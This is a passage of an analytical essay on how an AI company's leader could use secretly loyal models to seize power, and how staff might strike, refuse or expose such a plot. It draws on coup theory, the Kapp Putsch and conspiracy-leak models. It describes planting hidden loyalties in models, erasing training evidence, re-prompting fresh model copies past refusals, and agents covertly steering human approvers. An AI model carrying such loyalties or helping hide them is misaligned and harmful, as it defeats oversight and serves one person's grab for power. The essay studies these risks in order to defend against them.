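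If three of the ten researchers walk out, the company stops, but the leader still has everyone he needs for the plot. He would still have them if all ten left, even though researchers make up two-thirds of the workforce. The two leads have much more power over him. If both refuse, the company cannot run and the plot cannot proceed, but if only one refuses, the leader can ask the other. The same is true of the two administrators.

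Suppose that three of the leader's 14 employees, picked at random, refuse to do any more work for him. Of the 364 possible trios, 120 consist entirely of researchers, 12 include both leads, and 12 include both administrators. Any of these 144 would stop the company, a chance of about 40 per cent. Only the 24 that include both leads or both administrators would stop the plot, a chance of about 7 per cent.

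These results depend on the model already existing. If the leader needs a better model that will take another six months of research, he also needs eight researchers to keep working. Eleven people must then contribute to the plot, but only three of them have to know about it. Three of the researchers could stop him by striking over their pay, even if they never learned of the plot. They would lose this power once the better model was ready.

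A small seizure group is not always hard to block. Suppose the leader needed both post-training leads to build in the loyalty. The seizure group would have four members, and either lead could stop the plot by refusing, even though the company could carry on with only one of them. The difficulty of blocking a seizure therefore depends on how easily the leader could replace someone who refuses, as well as on how many people he needs.

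He also has to find people who will agree. Suppose each lead and each administrator independently has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one of the two leads agrees is 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent, and the same goes for the administrators, so his chance of finding both accomplices is 0.19², or about 4 per cent. If he asks people one at a time and fails, at least two have heard about the plan and turned it down. But he may have chosen his senior staff for their loyalty to him. If each has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing, his chance of finding both accomplices rises to 56 per cent.

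### Hard cases

An administrator who has not been told of any plot might receive a strange request for a large amount of computing power, suspect that something is wrong and decide not to ask. Whether she belongs to the seizure group depends on how a conscientious colleague would have responded to the same request and explanation. If he would also have accepted the explanation, the plan did not need her to look away. If he would have asked questions that the leader could not answer, the plan depended on her choosing not to know, and it makes sense to count this as knowing help. Criminal law often treats deliberate ignorance similarly.

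A helper can also know what she is doing but not what it is for. For example, a post-training lead might give a model a hidden disposition because she believes it serves a lawful, secret defence programme. She knows she is hiding something from her colleagues but not that she is helping the leader seize power, so her help is unwitting and she falls outside the seizure group.

The definition is still useful even though a good enough liar could reduce any seizure group to himself, because some lies are much harder to believe than others. A plotter can most easily deceive people whose tasks reveal little about their purpose, such as staff asked to provide more computing power, a request with dozens of innocent explanations. It is harder to deceive someone told to make a model secretly obey one named executive, because that instruction has very few innocent explanations and the person has to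 understand it well enough to make it work. The table therefore puts at least one member of the post-training staff in the seizure group but leaves out the people who sell the model.

The deceived lead is still dangerous to the leader because she holds information that could expose him, and she might stop helping if she learned the truth. The people who could ruin a plot by talking can therefore outnumber the seizure group.

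Someone who knows the plan but thinks it justified belongs to the seizure group. She might believe that someone worse will take power if her leader does not, or that the law is on his side. Her help still counts as knowing because she knows the facts, even if she does not agree that the seizure is illegitimate.

Finally, a plot may need people outside the company. Davidson told AXRP that he does not expect armed forces to hand their drones and robots to a general-purpose model. They would more likely use hundreds of specialised systems, which a company's secretly loyal model would have to help build in a way that left the plotters in control. He thinks building in that control may turn out to be impossible. Military contractors might check the designs, and armed forces already guard against foreign spies inside their suppliers. A company leader who could not get past these checks by deception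 would need a knowing accomplice in the government or the armed forces.

The seizure group would then include someone outside the company. Suppose the 15-person company sells its model to a defence ministry with two procurement officials, and the leader needs one of them to knowingly approve a compromised system. The seizure group grows from three to four. The two officials can block the plot if both refuse, although neither works for the company. The ten researchers still cannot block it.

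Soldiers who stay in their barracks during a coup are harder to classify. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson argued on AXRP that a minority can carry out a coup if it convinces the rest of the armed forces that it has already won. He thought that secretly controlling 10 per cent of a country's military AI systems might be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis. Soldiers who stay put may know what is happening, and the coup may depend on their inaction. But they are not in the seizure group, because the plotters do not need them to do any work. For the same reason, they could stop the coup only by acting against it, not by refusing to work.

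## What staff can do: strike, refuse or expose

Employees whose work the plotters no longer need are in the same position as the soldiers in their barracks. For most of them, acting against the plot would mean telling someone about it. Strikes, refusals and reports each need different people and information, so a plan can make one useless without affecting the others.

### Three powers

A strike works when so many people stop work at once that the company cannot replace them in time. They need to know what the leader is doing and that their colleagues object too. When OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return, they knew their colleagues objected.

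Soldiers who oppose a coup may not resist it because they do not know their comrades oppose it too. In Filan's interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes how plotters exploit this by gathering the senior officers, announcing that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and waiting to see whether anyone contradicts them.

Staff have almost no power to strike against a covert plan, because they do not know it exists. They might still delay it by accident. In the hypothetical 15-person company, for example, the researchers could strike over pay while the leader needed a better model. But the prospect of a strike will only deter a leader who expects his staff to discover the plan in time.

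One person's refusal can stop a leader's plan if he needs her help and cannot find a willing substitute. When the plan is covert, the people he has to tell have this power, and some of those he deceives have a weaker form of it. For example, an administrator who does not suspect a coup can still turn down a strange request because it breaks the company's rules. This may be enough to stop the plan if the rules also bind the leader.

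Davidson told Filan that a ruler who depends on many human helpers has to justify what he asks of them. If a leader gives a task to an obedient AI system instead, no employee can refuse to do it.

Exposing a plot takes one person with evidence and someone outside the plot who will act on it. The person with the evidence can be easy to replace and does not need her colleagues to agree with her. A covert plan leaves staff with this power and can succeed only if nobody uses it effectively in time. People who refuse to join the plot can also expose it, because the leader has told them what he intends, and they will still know this if he dismisses them and cuts off their access.

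### The chance that somebody reports

Suppose *k* people are in a position to report a plot, each does so with probability *p*, and their decisions are independent. The chance that they all stay silent is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

The table applies this to four invented groups.

| Group | Number of people | Chance that each reports | Chance of at least one report |
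|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits chosen for their skills | 5 | 20% | 67% |
| Recruits chosen for their loyalty | 5 | 2% | 10% |
| Observers with ordinary access | 200 | 1% | 87% |
| Observers after the leader restricts access | 20 | 1% | 18% |

Staff can matter more as observers than as participants. A leader can make betrayal by his accomplices unlikely by picking them carefully, but he has less control over the observers, whom he did not choose. Although each of the 200 observers is less likely to report him than even a loyal recruit is, together they are far more dangerous to him than his accomplices.

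A real plot would face both groups. With five skilled recruits and 200 observers, the chance of a report is 96 per cent. Replacing the recruits with loyal ones reduces that chance only to 88 per cent. If the leader then cuts the number of observers to 20, the chance falls to 26 per cent. The leader therefore has a strong reason to limit who can see his work, and can probably find a respectable excuse, such as protecting the company's secrets.

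The 1 per cent is the chance that an observer notices something odd, understands what it means and reports it. For example, the chances of these three steps might be 50, 20 and 10 per cent, which multiply to 1 per cent. Sales staff may have no chance of seeing anything odd, so they add to the headcount but not to *k*. As AI agents take over research, *k* can fall without anyone losing their job, because fewer people read the code and the training data.

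### When people do not decide independently

Assuming that staff act independently of one another is convenient but unrealistic, because they hear the same cover story, work under the same managers and know what happened to the last person who complained.

Suppose there is an even chance that the cover story convinces all 200 observers, so that nobody reports. If it fails, each of them has a 2 per cent chance of reporting. The average is still 1 per cent per person, but the chance of at least one report falls to 49 per cent, from 87 per cent when each person decides independently. With 20 observers, it falls only from 18 to 17 per cent. Shared influences like this reduce the chance of a report most when there are many observers.

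Staff may also leave reporting to one another. If each of the 200 thinks that somebody better placed will speak up, and this reduces each person's chance of reporting from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one report is 18 per cent. Twenty observers who felt responsible, each with a 1 per cent chance of reporting, would give the company about the same protection.

One person's report may also prompt colleagues to come forward with what they saw. Their accounts can make the first report much easier to believe, though this influence does not make anyone more likely to report first.

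### How long conspiracies stay secret

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate *p* from real secrets. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. In his model, the chance that a secret has come out after *t* years is:

*L* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*tφ*</sup>, where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

Here *N* is the number of people keeping the secret and *p* is the chance that any one of them reveals it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. Grimes took three secrets that had come out, assumed that each had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the lowest value of *p* that fitted.

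In 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis until Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972. Frederic Whitehurst revealed that the FBI's forensic laboratory was using unsound methods that had helped to convict innocent people.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Lowest leak rate per person per year |
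|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest of these rates to be generous to the conspiracy theories. He found that if all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had known of a hoax, it would have had a 95 per cent chance of coming out within 3.7 years. For a secret to have less than a 5 per cent chance of coming out in five years, no more than about 2,500 people could know it.

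These results suggest that small plots are unlikely to be exposed. Ross points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that at the same rate, a conspiracy of 100 people would have about a 4 per cent chance of exposure in a century. A seizure group of three would have about a 0.006 per cent chance in five years, or about 0.4 per cent even at the FBI rate. Grimes suspected that conspiracies that stay secret do so mainly by keeping their numbers low.

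The original paper also contained a mathematical error. If conspirators die and nobody replaces them, *φ* falls over time, but Grimes applied its latest value to all the earlier years. Some of his curves therefore showed a fall in the chance that a secret had already come out, which is impossible. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) criticized this in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced *tφ* with the integral of *φ* over the period, which adds up the risk from each moment. The main results did not change, because they assumed a constant number of conspirators.

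In the corrected model, *φ* is still a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the model takes about three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure even if millions of people know the secret. This limit matters little for small groups, but it makes very large conspiracies look safer from exposure than they would be.

The data are a bigger problem. For PRISM, Grimes counted the agency's entire staff. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the estimated leak rate would be 100 times higher. Grimes acknowledged that he had probably overcounted, which he did deliberately to get the lowest plausible rate.

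But in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) notes a bias in the opposite direction. A sample of exposed conspiracies can't include secrets that never came out, so it may make people look more talkative than they are. He also disputes the length Grimes gives for the Tuskegee case. Grimes counted from 1947, when doctors were withholding a known cure, but researchers had been deceiving the subjects since 1932. With so few cases and errors in both directions, the estimated rates are very weak evidence of how likely an employee of an AI company would be to expose a plot.

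The philosopher M Dentith, whose critique Hagen discusses, raises the most useful objection here. Grimes set out to model conspirators who give themselves away, but Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst were observers who learned of the wrongdoing through their work and exposed it without having taken part. Three cases prove little about who usually exposes such secrets.

### When a report changes nothing

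Hagen uses Grimes's own cases to show that a single leak often does not end a conspiracy, contrary to what Grimes assumes. In 2006, seven years before Snowden's leak, the AT&T technician Mark Klein alleged that his company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. The press covered it and Congress took an interest, but little changed. Two of the agency's employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm without much effect. Snowden succeeded because he brought proof.

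The other two cases were similar. Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before anyone took notice. A group that included another Public Health Service employee sent an editorial about it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing happened. Whitehurst wrote to his superiors hundreds of times between 1992 and 1997.

If each report from the 200 observers had a one in four chance of leading to action, the chance that at least one did so would fall from 87 to 39 per cent. Reports can also take effect too late. One that takes six years may still end a surveillance programme, but it would not stop someone who planned to seize power within months.

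Staff at an AI company could prove misuse most easily if they had a request that was hard to explain away. A written instruction to build a secret loyalty into an AI model, for example, would alarm almost anyone who read it. But an employee who had only a record of unusual computing use would need to find someone with enough knowledge of the systems to ask what the computing was for and the authority to demand an answer.

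### What a secret loyalty might leave behind

A plotter who wants a model to be secretly loyal has to change its training, which could leave evidence. He might add examples in which the model quietly puts his interests first, or reward it for doing so. Copies of those examples could survive in backups. Logs might also record who started and approved the training run, and which data it used.

A stored copy of the model is also evidence, because the later tests that Davidson mentioned could reveal what the plotter did to it. The plotter can check his work only against tests available at release.

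More people can discover evidence that lasts. Someone who joins the company two years after the training run can still examine the data, and so can an investigator who has never worked there. A leader who plants a loyalty in a model therefore takes a bigger risk if he expects to need years before he can act than if he needs only weeks.

Someone misusing the company's AI to take power could try to destroy the evidence, but an administrator might notice missing logs or ask why he wants to delete an old model. If AI systems loyal to him manage the records, there may be nobody to question him. Evidence is also useless if it comes to light after he has taken power and can decide who runs the tests.

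A leader who privately used his exclusive access would leave less evidence. He would not have altered the model, so no later test of it could reveal what he did. The evidence would mainly be records of his requests and computing use, and the company might not keep some of these if he were exempt from monitoring.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, prohibits developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report serious dangers. These employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

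Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with their officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses one of them, the company does not have to share it with that person. This exception would matter a great deal if the chief executive were the plotter, but it would help only if the other directors were willing to act against him.

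The act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would probably qualify, but an infrastructure administrator who noticed a strange request might not. The two groups most likely to see a covert seizure in progress could therefore have different protection.

SB 53 also might not cover a power grab. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that helps its company's leader take power, on his orders, might do none of these. The employee might have a stronger case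 if she could show that the company had broken the act's ban on false statements about how it manages catastrophic risks.

California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who report to a government agency what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. Reporting a plan to overthrow the government would clearly qualify. But an employee may have seen only an unexplained training run or a gap in the logs, and may not be able to say which law anyone has broken.

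In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. As introduced, it would protect contractors as well as employees, and it would cover reports about substantial dangers to public safety or national security even if nobody had broken a law. Workers who faced retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not use contracts to make them give up these rights.

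Whistleblower protection laws mostly compensate people after an employer has punished them. They may persuade a hesitant employee to speak by reducing her risk. But they would do little to restrain a leader who expected to control the courts before her case was over.

### A resignation and three dismissals

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly", referring to Anthropic and OpenAI. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that he had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the initial stage of building a model, and that his post had 104 million views within a day.

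Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Curi says that several other colleagues still at Anthropic also endorsed his concerns. The independence assumption ignores this kind of mutual encouragement.

Coxon objected to a race that both companies were running in public, so he could make his case, and readers could judge it, without confidential documents. Someone trying to expose a covert seizure would need evidence that outsiders could not get. She would also have to consider when to leave, because resigning at the first suspicion would cut off her access before she found proof.

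On 1 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers. The company told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that they handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). They were accused of sharing it with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

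The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, denied the allegations in an open letter a week later. They wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI replied that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

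The circumstances of the firings might make an outsider suspect that OpenAI was retaliating, but they don't establish it. All three employees had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). They had also helped investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). But safety researchers often post about safety and are likely to handle sensitive information.

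The dismissals could still discourage other staff from reporting, even if OpenAI was entirely justified. An employee who hears about them may not know exactly what the three did or what the company prohibits. If that uncertainty halved each observer's chance of reporting from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one report from 200 observers would fall from 87 to 63 per cent.

OpenAI also has good reasons to stop staff from sharing confidential information. Someone who can copy documents for a safety organisation might also be able to copy them for a competitor or a foreign government. Controls that make it harder for a plotter to take a model's weights can also hinder an honest colleague trying to take proof of the plot. SB 53 avoids some of this conflict by naming officials who can receive a report, but its list does not include journalists or independent safety organisations.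 An employee who thinks only an independent safety organisation would understand her evidence may therefore have to choose between sending it there and keeping the act's protection.

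## Seizing power and keeping it, with and without automation

If a plot to seize power succeeds, its leader still has to govern. He needs officials who carry out his orders, police who enforce them and workers who keep the electricity on. Post-seizure cooperation is the work and obedience a new ruler needs to stay in power.

Keeping power takes the cooperation of many more people than seizing it. In a military coup, for example, a handful of people can take over a country that needs millions to run. Most of those millions never had to know about the plot. They learn of the seizure when everyone else does, and from then on they know whom they are working for. Secrecy therefore keeps them from striking only until the leader announces that he is in charge.

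### How a few soldiers can take a country

Davidson and colleagues give three examples of coups by small groups, taken from *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) by the political scientist Erica De Bruin. About 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in December 1967, and ten carried out the coup in Ghana on 31 December 1981. Davidson and colleagues date the Gabon coup to 1963, but it happened in February 1964, and French troops put M'Ba back in office within days.

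These coups were unusually small among the more than 200 that succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010. The figures also count the soldiers who took part rather than the seizure group. Some of those soldiers may have followed orders without knowing the plan, and some people who knew the plan may have stayed at home.

Ten soldiers could not have beaten the rest of Ghana's army in a fight, but Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which Davidson summarised for Filan, explains how such a small force can still win. Soldiers don't want to kill their comrades or fellow citizens, so each wants to be on the winning side and acts according to what he expects the others to do. Before a coup, an officer who hates the government obeys it because he correctly expects his colleagues to arrest him if he doesn't, even if they hate it too. After a successful coup, he obeys the plotters for the same reason.

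The plotters therefore have to change what everyone expects, which is why they so often capture a radio station. They announce that the senior generals support them and that the old government has fallen. They avoid claims that nobody would believe, such as that the whole country has always been on their side. Holding a few important buildings makes the announcement look true, and it is even more convincing if nobody contradicts it.

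A small model shows how much beliefs can matter. Suppose an officer gains *b* from ending up on the winning side, but dislikes the plotters, so that backing them costs him *c*. He thinks the coup will succeed with probability *q*. Backing it is worth *qb* − *c* to him, and backing the government is worth (1 − *q*)*b*, so he backs the coup when:

*q* > ½ + *c*/(2*b*)

If *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, an officer changes sides once he thinks the coup has more than a 70 per cent chance of succeeding. If every officer were like him, a broadcast that raised their estimates from 20 to 75 per cent would win them all over without improving anyone's opinion of the plotters. Only officers for whom *c* is at least as large as *b* would hold out whatever they heard.

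Real officers can also wait and see. Davidson and colleagues mention fear of bloodshed, inertia, and confusion that lasts until it is too late to act as reasons for this. An officer who waits helps the plotters nearly as much as one who joins. A coup by a few people therefore depends on passive acceptance by many others, and the fewer the plotters, the more acceptance they need. In Gabon, 150 soldiers could do nothing when France did not accept the result.

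Coups are rare in mature democracies partly because a plotter would have to overcome both soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that their colleagues will be loyal too.

### The Kapp Putsch

In March 1920 a force hundreds of times larger than the one in Ghana seized Berlin and lost it within five days. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to cut its army to 100,000 men. The government also wanted to get rid of the Freikorps, volunteer paramilitary units it had used against communist uprisings. On 29 February the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered two of the most powerful units to disband. One of them, the Ehrhardt Brigade, had 5,000 to 6,000 men stationed just outside Berlin.

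General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the regular troops around the capital, refused to accept the loss of the brigade. On 10 March he demanded that President Friedrich Ebert withdraw the order, call new elections and put him in command of the whole army. Ebert refused, and Noske told Lüttwitz to expect to resign. The next day Lüttwitz asked the brigade's commander, Hermann Ehrhardt, how soon he could occupy Berlin. He brought in the politicians who were supposed to govern afterwards only after that, which left them two days to prepare. They were a nationalist group that included Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant from East Prussia.

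The brigade set out at about ten in the evening on 12 March. The army command knew within an hour and told Noske. At one in the morning he asked his senior commanders to defend the government buildings. All but two refused to fire on the rebels. Noske had the warning in time, but he could not act on it without his officers' cooperation. The cabinet met at four. Ebert and the other Social Democrats in the government signed a call for a general strike and fled about ten minutes before the brigade reached the Brandenburg Gate.

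Kapp declared himself chancellor, and at first the army responded much as Singh's account would suggest. No troops resisted. The regular forces in Berlin and the commands in four eastern regions accepted the new government, the head of the navy declared his support, and most other commanders sympathised but waited. Officials in the eastern provinces also accepted it.

A general strike against Kapp's government began in Berlin on 14 March and had spread throughout Germany by the next day, with up to 12 million people taking part. Berlin had no gas, water, electricity or newspapers, and military units in the city could communicate only by courier. Well-known conservatives turned down posts in Kapp's cabinet, and the lower ranks of the civil service went on strike. The government promised elections, then threatened to execute strikers, but neither brought people back to work.

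Kapp gave up on 17 March. Lüttwitz tried to continue as a military dictator, but his commanders abandoned him and he resigned the following day.

The strike was probably the main reason for the collapse, but politicians from the centre and right also negotiated with the plotters from 15 March, offering them new elections and an amnesty if they resigned. Lüttwitz left with his full pension. These terms must have made it easier to give up, but the plotters would have had much less reason to accept them if they had been able to govern.

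The failed coup still led to many deaths. As the brigade marched out of Berlin, it fired on a hostile crowd and killed twelve people. In the Ruhr, workers turned the strike into an armed uprising, and more than 1,000 of them died when the army and Freikorps suppressed it.

### Why rulers need people afterwards

The American political scientist Gene Sharp's general theory of power fits the Kapp Putsch well. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he argued that rulers have no power of their own and depend on cooperation that people can withdraw. Rulers need other people to accept their authority, do the work, provide skills and knowledge, hand over money and materials, and punish anyone who disobeys.

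Sharp's argument is close to La Boétie's, but he goes further into why people obey. They do so out of habit, self-interest, a sense of duty and fear. Even when fear leaves people little choice, a ruler still depends on cooperation, because he needs soldiers and police to obey him and carry out his threats. Kapp could threaten to execute strikers, but he could not execute 12 million people, and he needed most of them working.

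Refusal hurts a ruler only if he needs what people withhold. If he wants their land rather than their labour, he may not mind if they stop working. Sharp's theory is therefore strongest where a ruler depends on the people he rules, and automation could weaken that dependence.

Selectorate theory deals with a narrower group, the people whose support a leader needs to stay in office. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They call this group the winning coalition, a term that has a broader meaning in the theory of simple games. It is part of the selectorate, which is everyone with some say in who leads. In a democracy, the winning coalition may be close to half the voters, so a leader can please it most cheaply through things that benefit everyone, such as good schools. In a military dictatorship,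 it may be a few dozen officers, whom the leader can pay directly.

The theory also explains why those officers stay loyal. Suppose the selectorate has *S* members and the winning coalition has *W*. A supporter who helps a challenger take over cannot be sure that the challenger will keep him on. If new leaders pick their supporters roughly at random, his chance of a place is *W*/*S*. With 100 supporters from a pool of 10,000, that chance is 1 per cent, so each supporter risks a lot by switching sides. With 5,000 from the same pool, it is 50 per cent, and a rival can tempt them much more easily.

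Together, the theories help reconcile La Boétie's two claims, that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him and that four or five people keep him in place. The four or five resemble a winning coalition, which he has to reward. He needs everyone else to obey but doesn't have to please them. Kapp had the support of a good part of the army and still fell, because millions of people with no say in who led the country stopped doing the work it depended on.

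### Where the comparison with a company is weak

The coup plotters Singh describes want as many people as possible to believe that they have won, whereas someone planning a covert seizure of power inside an AI company wants nobody to think about a seizure. His staff don't have to guess what their colleagues will do, because they don't know there is anything to decide. His plan resembles a coup only in its last stage, when he claims power in public.

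An AI company's staff are also mostly different people from those who would have to obey its leader after he took over a state. He would need the state's officials, soldiers and electricity workers, hardly any of whom had ever worked for him. His researchers might have had enormous leverage before the seizure and almost none after it. But if the new government used the company's models for policing and administration, the engineers who kept those models running would have leverage over it, much as Berlin's electricity workers did in 1920.

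Employees have some advantages over citizens, since they can resign and join a competitor, while few Germans could have moved abroad to avoid being ruled by Kapp. But a lawful government called the 1920 strike against him, and trade unions with millions of members joined it. Most AI company staff have no union, and if a leader had already captured the state, there might be no lawful government left to call a strike.

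There may not even be a clear moment to stop work. Davidson told Filan that elected leaders can take over a state gradually by filling the courts and legislature with loyalists. He considers Venezuela the best example, a healthy democracy for decades that had become authoritarian by about 2020. People living through a slow takeover can disagree for years about whether it is happening, unlike the Germans who woke up on 13 March 1920 to find soldiers in the government quarter.

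### Automation and the people who run the company

Automation could reduce the number of people a leader needs to run his company, to seize power and to keep it. Most of the available figures are about running the company. Pistillo and colleagues report that in November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the figure was 3.1 in mid-August, and that before June the agents' total running time was below the humans' total working time. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase.

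Companies have a strong motive to automate further. Claude spends about 80 per cent of the time in its working sessions at Anthropic waiting for a person to respond, so human response time now limits how fast the work goes. Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier companies expect to remove people from AI research altogether between 2027 and 2028. OpenAI has stated a more modest goal of having an automated researcher by March 2028 that works under human supervision.

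The 5.7 figure measures how long agents run for each researcher, not how many people's work they do. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the August figure of 3.1 eight-hour workdays equals 24.8 hours of running time, which may come from many agents working at once, including agents that other agents have started. By the same arithmetic, 5.7 workdays are 45.6 hours.

The amount an agent achieves in an hour varies enormously. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or 110,000 agent workdays, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. A company can raise its ratio of agent to human workdays just by running more agents, whether or not it could manage with fewer people. Pistillo and colleagues therefore warn that such ratios will be inflated from now on, and OpenAI says it is uncertain how measures like the volume of code relate to actual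 research progress.

Between roughly February and July 2026, OpenAI's agents needed human help at least once in over half of the tasks they completed successfully that would have taken a person four to eight hours. By November, they were finishing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but they failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

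This unevenness matters because the company will still need people for the work that agents do worst. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and to become the main limit on progress. A specialist in one of those tasks could gain leverage even as most of her colleagues lose it.

The number of people it takes to block a training run also depends on whether the company dismisses those it no longer needs. In the earlier example, a run needed 20 specialists and the company could find 30, so any 11 could block it by refusing. If agents take over 15 of the 20 jobs, the run needs only five people, and 26 of the 30 would have to refuse. But if the company then dismisses all but six and cannot get the others back in time, any two of those six can block the run.

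No published figure shows how long an AI company could keep running if a particular team stopped work. So far, both companies have hired quickly while using more agents, so the agents seem to have added to the staff's output more than they have replaced staff. That could change without much warning, because a company might not find out that it no longer needs a team until the team has left.

### Automation and accomplices

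AI could also do specialist work that a plotter would otherwise need a knowing helper to do. In the invented 15-person company, the leader needed one post-training lead and one administrator. If an AI system can and will do the lead's part, the seizure group falls from three people to two, and the leads can no longer block the plot by refusing.

A model that refuses to help a plotter is as much of an obstacle as a lead who refuses, but the lead will remember what he asked. He can put the same request to a fresh copy of the model with a better cover story, as often as he likes, and the copy will have no record of the earlier attempts unless the company keeps logs and a person or another system checks them.

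Davidson and colleagues expect the first secret loyalty to be the hardest to create, because other models involved in the work might detect and oppose it. The loyal models could then pass it on to other models, so a plotter might need several accomplices to create the first loyalty but none after that.

AI can also turn people who might have become suspicious into unwitting helpers. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secretly been told to favour one option, and the people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. A manager who has to approve a change to a model's training may rely on an agent's summary of it, and a plotter who controls the agent would not need to deceive the manager directly. The trial did not test experts making decisions of this kind, and they might be harder to steer. Still, it suggests that requiring a person's approval gives little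 protection if the person depends on AI to understand the request.

Automation adopted for convenience can also remove observers. At OpenAI, several teams have held office hours to help researchers fix failed experiments. Fewer researchers now come because coding agents solve their problems, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. This is good for research, but someone trying to give a model a hidden loyalty would once have had to fix a failed experiment alone or show it to a colleague, and could now turn to a coding agent instead.

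### Automation and staying in power

Davidson and colleagues fear that a new ruler could defeat a strike by replacing the strikers with AI. Davidson gave Filan the example of a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied and the country could not function well without those people's cooperation. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI might have let the soldiers govern without it.

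How far this would work depends on the kind of labour. Many of the civil servants who went on strike in 1920 did paperwork, which AI can increasingly do, but Berlin's gas, water and electricity needed people on site. Suppose a city's power stations need 400 skilled operators and the city has 500, so that 101 of them can cut off the electricity by refusing to work. If machines take over 300 of the jobs, the stations need only 100 operators, and 401 of the 500 would have to refuse.

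Automating those jobs would require robots as well as software. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 once mass-produced. They add that robots need major technical progress before they can match people at every task. OpenAI's agent workdays don't show how soon that will happen, because they measure computer work at a company unusually keen to automate it. The number of people needed to keep power will therefore probably fall later than the number needed to run an AI company.

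A ruler could replace his supporters as well as his opponents. In selectorate theory, replacing officers with obedient machines reduces *W*, the number of supporters he needs. If he needs ten supporters instead of 100 from a pool of 10,000, each one's chance of keeping a place under a rival falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so they have even more reason to stay loyal. If he needs none, he doesn't have to reward anyone, and nobody can bring him down by changing sides.

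A plotter has to offer his accomplices something, most obviously a share of power. But an administrator who helped him take over a fully automated state would have to rely on his goodwill, because he would no longer need her. The better AI becomes at keeping a ruler in power, the less reason accomplices have to trust his promises. If they foresee this, they could be harder to recruit while he still needs them.

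A ruler who survives the first months also has to pay for his government, and citizens have less to bargain with if he can do without their taxes. Governments that live off oil tend to be less accountable than those that live off taxes, because they depend less on their citizens being productive. Davidson and colleagues suggest that income from AI could have the same effect. Kapp might still have fallen within a week even if he had not needed Germans' taxes, because he needed their electricity at once.

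### Why the order matters

The dangers depend a good deal on which people a leader can do without first.

| Whom AI can replace first | What becomes easier | Who could still stop the leader |
|---|---|---|
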